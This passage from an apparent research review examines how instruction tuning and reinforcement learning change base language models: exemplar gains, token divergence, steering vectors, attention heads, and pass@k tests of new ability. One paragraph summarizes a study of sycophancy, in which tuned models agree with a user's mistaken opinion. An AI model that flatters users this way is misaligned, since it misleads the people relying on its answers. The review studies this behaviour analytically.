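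The researchers varied the number of exemplars in training and testing separately on a subset of tasks and found no consistent pattern, although format match would also predict the highest accuracy when the two numbers are equal. Most of the benefit came from the first exemplar, and accuracy levelled off or fell beyond about five. Including any exemplars in the prompt seems to matter much more than matching their number to training.

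### Changing the tasks in the tuning data

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also varied which tasks the tuning data covered. They tuned four versions of a model and tested each on two tasks that ask whether one text follows from or answers another. The tuning data included the test task itself, a closely related task, only less related language-understanding and text-generation tasks, or only text-generation tasks. The model tended to do better when the tuning data was closer to the test task, but with only two test tasks the trend was not statistically significant.

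The tuned LLaMA-2 13B and its base model with exemplars performed most alike on tasks unlike anything in the tuning data. Of six tasks selected from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tests, the base model with exemplars could solve every one that the tuned model solved.

They also tuned models to write their own exemplars before answering, and gave those exemplars to the base model. They conclude from the base model's performance that the tuned model had generalized to new tasks. If a tuned model can write suitable exemplars itself, a user's exemplars may add little, which could explain a low exemplar gain. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's final answer may not depend on the exemplars it has just written.

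This evidence favours the view that tuning lets models use existing abilities without worked examples in the prompt. However, the tuning data came mostly from ordinary language datasets rather than long worked solutions. Tuning on thousands of solved mathematics problems could add abilities that this experiment could not have detected.

### Checkpoints from open models

Developers of open models increasingly release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 such checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to study how varied the models' responses are. They include the base model, an assistant and a reasoning model each saved after supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and six models whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. Running GSM8K on the same checkpoints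 with and without exemplars would show where in post-training the exemplar gain changes, but no published study appears to have done so.

The closest results concern uses of the prompt other than eliciting reasoning or giving worked examples. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether OLMo-2-7B can recall information established earlier in the prompt. The base model failed 194 of 400 times. Failures fell to 58 after supervised tuning, 49 after preference training and 48 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the improvement came with supervised tuning, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

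*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports the opposite for several popular open models. After supervised tuning with a chat template, they became worse at finding a fact in a long text. The paper attributes this to a learned bias in attention, not to a catastrophic loss of the ability to retrieve information. It also finds that common open tuning datasets contain few examples whose answer depends on material in the prompt. Marking those examples in the training data and adding the same marker when using the model reduced the problem.

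### Data that would make exemplars matter more

If ordinary tuning data contain few prompts with useful exemplars, tuning should usually make models worse at using exemplars, not generally more sensitive to them. On MMLU, both the T5 and the Qwen experiments produced models that scored lower with exemplars than without them. Training on single questions should therefore not produce the large gains that Munjal and colleagues' tuned models got from exemplars. That study's JSON prompt or decoding method is a more likely cause, unless the models were trained on an unusual mix of data.

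Fine-tuning a model on problems it can't solve without the exemplars should increase their influence. Symbol tuning creates such problems by replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary ones. According to figures cited in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, symbol tuning raised Flan-PaLM 540B's average accuracy on 11 language tasks, with exemplars in the prompt, from 82.2% to 84.4%.

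Sorensen and colleagues tried a broader version, which they call Spectrum Tuning. They trained base models on a description of a task followed by many randomly ordered examples, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The models learned to predict each output from the description and the examples before it. The data came from more than 40 sources, and the researchers tested the models on held-out sources.

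In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tests, the newly tuned models were more accurate than their base models in three, less accurate in two and about the same in ten. On a test of predicting which numbers a person will judge to fit a pattern, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 70.2% for Gemma-3-12B and from 62.5% to 69.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned models also assigned higher probability to the correct answers in 14 of the 15 comparisons. So tuning can preserve, and sometimes improve, a model's use of examples in the prompt, but these tests concern preferences and patterns, not multi-step reasoning.

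Exemplar gain can also rise because accuracy without exemplars falls. Lee and colleagues' results include an example, although they don't present it this way. When they trained Qwen's value matrix on humanities questions with some few-shot prompts, the model's zero-shot accuracy on STEM fell by 18 points. Seven exemplars recovered most of the loss, so the exemplar gain rose from 1.1 points to 13.0. After training, the model depended more on exemplars and was less accurate both with and without them.

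This resembles the pattern in Munjal and colleagues' GSM8K scores more closely than any other result from controlled tuning. Narrow tuning may have disrupted how the model approached unfamiliar questions, and exemplars may have partly restored its earlier approach. But this is only one result, from a small model that had already been instruction-tuned, and the questions were multiple-choice.

A search found no controlled tests in which instruction tuning a base model increased its exemplar gain on multi-step mathematics. When Fu and colleagues tuned FlanT5-3B only on prompts with exemplars, which might be expected to increase this gain, its accuracy without exemplars improved too.

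## Comparisons of the internal workings of base and tuned models

Accuracy scores can show that tuning changed how a model responds to worked examples, but not what changed inside the model. Researchers study these internal changes by giving the base and tuned versions of an open model the same text and comparing how each computes the next token. The model represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer updates. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The final activations determine the next-token probabilities.

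Some studies only observe these numbers, which can show where two models differ but not whether the difference affects the answer. Others change a token or some activations and let the model continue. This can show that a change is enough to produce a behaviour, but training may have produced the same behaviour in another way.

### Tokens that change after tuning

The simplest comparison uses only the models' next-token probabilities. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had tuned models respond to 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's response so far, then checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Tokens outside the top three were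 similarly rare for two other pairs of models.

Most of the tokens that changed were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of refusals. The tokens that carried a response's facts were usually the base model's top-ranked tokens too, and the two models differed less as the response went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant. In support, they showed that strong base models could match or beat some tuned ones in response ratings when the prompt contained a general instruction and just three exemplars written in an assistant's style.

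These percentages overstate how similar the models are. The base model predicted each token from text the tuned model had already written, so its own mistakes never affected later predictions. If 22% of tokens aren't its first choice, it would have chosen a different token at about 45 places in a 200-token response. The requests were also general, so the results provide little evidence about mathematics, where a single token can decide the answer.

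*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested how much the changed tokens matter. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The divergence between the base model's probabilities and the trained model's, which is zero when they are identical, was near zero at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for another.

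They then let the base model write solutions to AIME problems, but had the first trained version choose the token wherever the divergence was high. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Conversely, substituting 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%. Zhang and colleagues' token-swapping test on a smaller model gave a similar result, so changing a small share of tokens can change performance substantially.

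Even where the divergence was high, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The team infers that reinforcement learning steers the model toward reasoning it could already have produced. But picking the right one of three plausible tokens, dozens of times in one solution, may be a large part of reasoning well.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes were spread throughout the response rather than concentrated near the start. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' results, since two of their three tuned models had only supervised training, but the measures differ. A token whose probability rises from 40% to 95% may rank first both before and after tuning, so the change would affect the divergence but not the ranking.

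### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares the components of LLaMA with those of Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version, and repeats much of the analysis on Mistral-7B.

They first estimated how much each prompt word affected each response word, by approximating how far the response word's probability would fall if the prompt word were removed. From this they calculated how consistently each prompt word influenced the whole response. The words that stated the instruction scored higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets of requests (on one set, for example, 1.56 against 1.27). Within Vicuna, these words also scored higher when the response did what the user had asked.

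Wu and colleagues worked out which pairs of words each attention head tends to connect. They looked at 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and at 3,000 frequent verbs for comparison. In the lowest eight layers, an average of 66% of the heads that changed had gained connections for an instruction verb, compared with 50% for an ordinary verb, the share expected from random change. They also report a similar rise in LLaMA's middle layers, but the difference (62% against 51%) isn't statistically significant.

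To study the feed-forward networks, they found the main directions in the weights, listed the words closest to each one, and asked ChatGPT what kind of task the list would suit. After tuning, the share of directions suited to writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and the share suited to coding from 28.6% to 29.5%, while translation fell by one percentage point. Mathematics rose from 5.0% to 5.2%, which could easily be chance. The networks therefore seem to have kept most of what they held before tuning. But a list of related words is a poor guide to multi-step reasoning, so tuning could have changed that ability without affecting these figures.

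Wu and colleagues didn't switch off any of the altered heads, so their findings don't show that those heads cause the tuned model's behaviour. They also analysed instructions rather than exemplars. If instructions have more influence after tuning, exemplars may have relatively less. That would help explain why Cheng and colleagues' strong tuned models coped with scrambled solutions when the prompt also told them to reason step by step.

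### Steering a base model toward reasoning

Researchers can also add a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to a model's activations while it writes. If a vector makes a base model check its work, the model must already have had some capacity to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used this to compare base models with reasoning models trained from them. The method has four steps:

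1. The reasoning model answers questions from a broad multiple-choice test, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence it writes.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to describe each sentence using only a few features, sorts the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories. These are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Another language model names them.
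3. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions. Wherever the two prefer different next tokens, the researchers note the category and train a vector for it that pushes the base model toward the reasoning model's token. A small extra network sets the strength of the push.
4. To solve new problems, the two models run side by side as a hybrid. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model chooses the token with that category's vector added.

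The base model therefore writes the solution, while the reasoning model decides when to steer it and toward which kind of step. Venhoff and colleagues measured success by the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The tests covered four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, which had only reinforcement learning, and four R1-Distill models, which had supervised tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. All columns except the last are for MATH-500.

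| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery | Recovery on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% | 71.3% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 49.7% | 87.8% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 93.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 5.7% | −3.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% | −3.4% |
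| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18.3% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 31.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 29.1% |

Across these two benchmarks and a third set of mathematics problems, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% figure appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four distilled models alone average 8.5%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while training on another model's traces teaches it new ones. This makes sense, since a distilled model is trained to imitate a teacher that may reason differently.

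The best evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter models. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B share a base model and reach similar scores on MATH-500, but their hybrids scored 81.8% and 66.4%, respectively. Control experiments on two ORZ models also show that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

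However, the hybrid needs the reasoning model at every token. The vectors were also trained on that model's solutions, so they may add more than the timing of steps the base model could already perform. Steering shows that a base model can produce much better reasoning when another model selects the kind of step to take next, but not that reinforcement learning works by teaching a model when to use each kind of step. The controls didn't include a fixed opening such as "Okay", so some of the hybrid's gain may come from a better start, as with Wang and colleagues' cues.

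The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be bad at capturing what distillation changed. The difference in decoding could also have lowered recovery, because the hybrids used greedy decoding while the reasoning models used sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Jia and Mu attributed a distilled model's very low GSM8K score to greedy decoding, and a hybrid that imitates such a model might have the same problem.

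Instruction tuning is closer to distillation than to reinforcement learning, because both instruction tuning and distillation train a model on responses from other sources. If the contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning holds, the likelihood explanation may fit instruction tuning less well than reinforcement learning. But all nine models were trained for long reasoning, and an ordinary assistant's tuning data may contain few solutions as long or as unfamiliar as R1's.

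### Heads that respond to exemplars

Few internal comparisons of base and tuned models include exemplars. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used them in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, with simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They recorded each attention head's average output on prompts with ten exemplars. They then shuffled the exemplars' answers, inserted the recorded outputs one head at a time, and measured how much each raised the probability of the correct answer. The combined output of the 20 heads that raised it most is a *function vector*, a steering vector that makes the model perform the task. They made a second set of vectors from short instructions instead of exemplars.

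Vectors made from examples worked in both base and tuned models, while vectors made from instructions worked much better in tuned models. In OLMo-2-7B, the instruction vectors improved after supervised tuning and again after preference training, but barely changed in the final reinforcement learning stage. The models mostly used different attention heads for the two kinds of prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds shared only 4 of their top 20 heads, both before and after tuning.

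Davidson and colleagues infer that tuning leaves the heads that respond to exemplars largely unchanged and adds another way for the model to identify the task. The evidence for the first part is indirect, because an equal number of shared heads doesn't prove that the exemplar heads work as before. The researchers also added the tuned models' instruction vectors to the corresponding base models. This raised accuracy in three base models nearly to the level the vectors produced in the tuned versions, but had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy in the Llama-3.2 models. The three base models that improved could evidently do the task once the vectors identified it for them.

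If tuning adds a way to use instructions and leaves the use of exemplars intact, exemplars should help a tuned model less than a base model, because the tuned model can get from the instruction what the base model gets only from exemplars. Munjal and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, but the comparison is loose because these one-word tasks, unlike GSM8K, involve no written reasoning.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more overlap by looking for a different kind of head. Some heads in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B have outputs that translate directly into words describing the task, such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and exemplars. On 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of these heads or the strength of their output. Both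 tended to increase with more exemplars in the prompt. Strengthening the heads artificially corrected some wrong answers.

A badly chosen exemplar can also activate the heads for the wrong task. The exemplars in one prompt were meant to pair each product with its maker, but one paired the missile Hwasong-6 with "North Korea". Asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model gave the country, "America", instead of the maker, Dodge. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a possible mechanism for both prompt variance and exemplar influence, at least on tasks that a word or two can describe.

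Tuning can increase the influence of some parts of the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The attention heads that carry the stated opinion already existed in the base model. After tuning, the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed. Those ten were chosen for their strength in the tuned model, which exaggerates the increase, but there was also an increase across all the opinion-carrying heads. An opinion isn't an exemplar, but the result is evidence against any version of the prior explanation in which tuning makes models rely less on the prompt in general.

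### Repeated items in the prompt

Base and tuned models also differ in how they handle a word they have already seen. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters classify words as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. Ren and Wang measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels, and how much this difference grew after a word's first appearance.

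By the fourth appearance, the log-odds of the right label had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model, however many words separated the appearances. With natural logarithms, a rise of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. Most tuned models gained less, and in five of the eight the benefit clearly faded as the gap between appearances grew. In two, repetition made the right label less likely. The pattern was similar when the models had to complete sentences.

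Ren and Wang then disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted the benefit of repetition. The benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base Llama 3 8B, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the tuned version. The tuned model apparently relies much less on attention to earlier appearances. In another test, when they replaced the earlier labels with dots, repetition still helped the base models a little but hurt seven of the eight tuned ones.

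The prompts are lists of exemplars, although the paper calls them zero-shot. In each prompt, "tiger" is labeled "living", other labeled words follow, and the model must label the last word. When that word is "tiger" again, the prompt already contains the answer. The results therefore suggest that tuned models copy less from a matching exemplar, which would mean that exemplars influence them less. The difference could also have arisen because only the tuned models received the list inside a chat template, or because a model that already gives "living" a high probability for "tiger" has less to gain from the exemplar. Ren and Wang don't know which part of post-training is responsible, but mention a general tendency to avoid repetition as one possible cause.

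The implications for worked solutions are less clear, because these rarely contain the new problem's answer. But if the fading with distance carries over, a tuned model should depend more on the last few exemplars than its base model does, and reordering the exemplars should affect it more.

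## Tests of whether post-training adds ability that base models lack

Steering can make a base model write much better solutions, so the base model must already have part of the ability that its post-trained version shows. People who argue about how much post-training adds often conflate three claims: that it adds no new abilities and only makes existing ones more reliable, that it combines existing skills in new ways, and that it teaches new skills if it runs long enough. Each could be true of a different kind of training. Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning on checkable answers, not instruction tuning.

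### The argument from repeated sampling

On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model has a 5% chance per try of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 60% chance per try on each of 75 of those 80 and no chance on the other 25 problems on the test.

| Tries per problem | Base, pass@k | Trained, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 45.0% |
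| 10 | 32.1% | 75.0% |
| 50 | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 79.5% | 75.0% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model overtakes it at about 54 tries because it can solve five more problems. If training had taught the model to solve ten new problems without losing any, its curve would level off at 90% and the base model would never catch up. When a base model does catch up, this suggests that training made the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

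Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B and to Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each with a version trained only by reinforcement learning, using the same prompt for both and no worked examples. On six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME, the trained models scored higher with one try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. Results were similar for programming and visual mathematics, although some of the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

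On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it as training went on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
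| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy with one try rose sharply, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries eventually fell. But these numbers don't support the paper's claim that base models consistently do better when given many tries. At 150 steps the trained model was a point ahead on MATH-500, and with each of the six training algorithms the paper compared, the trained model scored slightly above the base model on that test at 256 tries. Small differences at many tries also mean little on short tests. The fall that Verma saw at 64 tries, from 66.7% to 63.3%, equals one problem out of 30.

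A direct check on individual problems supports the main point. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its individual samples were correct.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough tries, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of finding the right one. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but the example shows how weak the test becomes at large k.

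Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the problems it seldom got right. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and, after setting aside one unclear case, 5 of 6 on AIME. Luck doesn't seem to explain most of these successes, though six problems are very few. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass every test.

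Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, using a stricter measure that counts a try only if both the steps and the answer are right. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked the steps of each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, but stayed behind on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 came out after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorized those answers.

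The gap was much less clear on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition test, where the base model needed only a few tries to solve most problems correctly. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. The checker could also account for some of the gap. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions and may be more likely to reject a short one that skips steps.

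They also offer a proof that rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is

μ = c · α + (1 − c) · β

Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that earn more than the average reward. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and let α and β be the average rewards for correct and flawed reasoning. Correct reasoning then earns (1 − c)(α − β) more than the overall average, and flawed reasoning earns c(α − β) less. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average is 0.41, so correct reasoning is 0.49 above it and flawed reasoning is 0.21 below. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common as long as α is greater than β, unless c is zero and there is no correct reasoning to strengthen.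 The proof explains how training makes correct reasoning more reliable, but it doesn't show that training can create it.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Most training runs may be too short to produce new skills. ProRL, a method that Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025, runs reinforcement learning for much longer, with several measures to stop the model's answers from becoming too uniform. They reported that it expands the range of problems a model can solve.

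Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested that claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave the ProRL models and their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model up to thousands of tries on each of 3,404 questions. The second ProRL version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

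In their tests on a hard version of graph colouring, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one try, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both models solved every question within 2,048 tries, so even this large gain was not a new ability in this sense. On three other tasks, the first ProRL version was still ahead at the largest number of tries, which is the best evidence here for a real expansion of ability.

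Some of the apparent losses are uncertain. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems in 8,192 tries, and the first ProRL version solved 25. Random guessing would almost certainly hit any AIME answer in that many tries, so it's hard to tell without reading the solutions whether the three-problem gap reflects lost ability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that accidental successes can matter at such large numbers of tries.

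When they followed the same kind of small model over 300 steps of another training recipe, the share of olympiad problems it could solve in 256 tries fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, so longer training isn't enough by itself. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that after progress had apparently stopped, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient scoring of the answer format. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the model solved problems previously out of its reach.

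The model's starting point may matter more than the length of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. But many of the base models in Yue and colleagues' study needed more than 32 tries to catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions, so the apparent gain in ability might disappear with more tries.

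### Combining skills the model already has

A model might be able to do every step of a problem but not put the steps together. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring these two abilities separately before post-training. Qu tests each primitive, a skill that the solution needs, by telling the model which operation to perform and giving it the input. The second measure, full-solution support, is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of tries.

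The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that result gives 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

Qu gave copies of three small models different supervised training. Some learned only the operation F, and others learned both operations separately. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

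| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

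In 17 of the 18 cases, you could predict whether a model would improve from whether it had solved any test problem beforehand. The exception was the Gemma model that had learned F and G separately, which improved without having solved any. Qu found that it had solved a few problems in the reinforcement learning data, 6 out of 2,000, so training had some correct answers to reinforce.

Performance on the primitives was a much poorer predictor of whether reinforcement learning would help. All three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, yet two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The three models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations almost always failed when asked for G alone, but all of them improved with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring primitives adds anything to measuring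 complete solutions.

This helps make sense of other studies that seem to disagree. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on two mathematical skills separately seldom carried over to problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve problems of three to five parts only if its supervised training had included some two-part ones. The results probably depend partly on whether the model ever combined the skills successfully during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues for this more generally, reporting that a model learns a new action once that action has succeeded in a certain number of groups of attempts, and that this number can be calculated in advance.

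Successful combinations can take a model well beyond its starting abilities. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more samples. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model trained on a number puzzle could handle more numbers than it had seen in training, as well as expressions of a new shape. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models trained to act over several turns stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew.

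There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills in new ways, at least in puzzles and in tasks where a model acts step by step. On ordinary mathematics problems, most of the gain still seems to be greater reliability.

### Skills that pretraining left out

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for basic skills that pretraining fails to provide. He trained 64 base models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens. One test stated five people's birth years and asked for one of them. When 500 tokens of unrelated text were mixed in, the Transformers (the design behind most current language models) answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time. Models with a substitute for attention that needs less computation scored between 72% and 98%.

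Another test required one more step of reasoning. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said that each of three others was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to say when a person in the second group was born. Almost every model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text.

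Allen-Zhu doubts that post-training can easily supply such skills, but he didn't post-train any of these models. He bases his view on two of his earlier studies. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free solutions didn't learn to correct mistakes during fine-tuning unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. In the other, models could recall facts but had trouble comparing or classifying them unless they first wrote them down. He recommends putting reasoning examples into pretraining data early.

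The result about writing facts down suggests that failures on the two-step question may overstate how much ability the models lack. The question requires the model to give the year immediately. If the model first wrote out whose birth year it needed, it would have two simple lookups to do, which the Transformers do almost perfectly. A prompt or a little tuning that made the model write this extra sentence might therefore fix the problem without teaching it a new skill.

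### Supervised training

Instruction tuning can train a model on solutions that it would almost never write itself, so the limits on reinforcement learning may not apply to it. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of tries. They conclude that learning from a stronger model can teach a model new ways of reasoning. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering recovered little of the gain in models trained on R1's solutions.

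In a more controlled comparison, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000-problem dataset, one with supervised tuning and one with reinforcement learning, and gave each model 256 tries per question.

| Benchmark | Base | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Olympiad problems | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |
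| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC23 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

Supervised tuning matched or beat the base model on all five tests and made no net difference on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning did better than supervised tuning on several tests when the model had only a few tries. On Minerva, for example, it scored 40.8% with one try, compared with 36.0% after supervised tuning. The supervised model solved 28 Minerva questions that the base model had missed, but failed 18 that the base model had solved.

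This is the closest evidence on whether instruction tuning adds mathematical ability, and it suggests that tuning can do so when the data contain many worked solutions. The large MATH-500 gains of small tuned models such as Llama3-3B also suggest this. Tuning on ordinary assistant data may add much less. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that much instruction following, format control and style training only stabilizes behaviour that the base model already produces. Their argument is theoretical and has no experiments, but it usefully explains why the name of a training method doesn't show whether it adds ability: a supervised model can learn from answers like its own or from solutions far beyond what it could produce.

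### Access and ability

Language models give every possible next token a nonzero probability, so a base model has some chance of writing any solution, including a proof that nobody has yet found. If any nonzero chance counted as ability, training could never add a new one. Li and Liu therefore count training as creating a capability only if it expands what the model can produce within a practical limit on sampling and search. Wu and colleagues use a similar criterion, as does Qu.

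There is some mathematical reason for a practical limit. When reinforcement learning penalizes a model for moving away from its base, the ideal result is

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of response y, R is the reward, and β (unrelated to the β above) sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its base. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. A correct response that the base model writes once in a thousand tries would then appear about 96% of the time. One that it writes once in a trillion tries would still appear only about once in 45 million, and in practice it would never come up during training.

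But how many tries to allow is a matter of choice. On the graph-colouring task, the same training looks like a new ability if the limit is one try and like better access to an existing ability if it is 2,048. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have about a 1% chance of success on each try.

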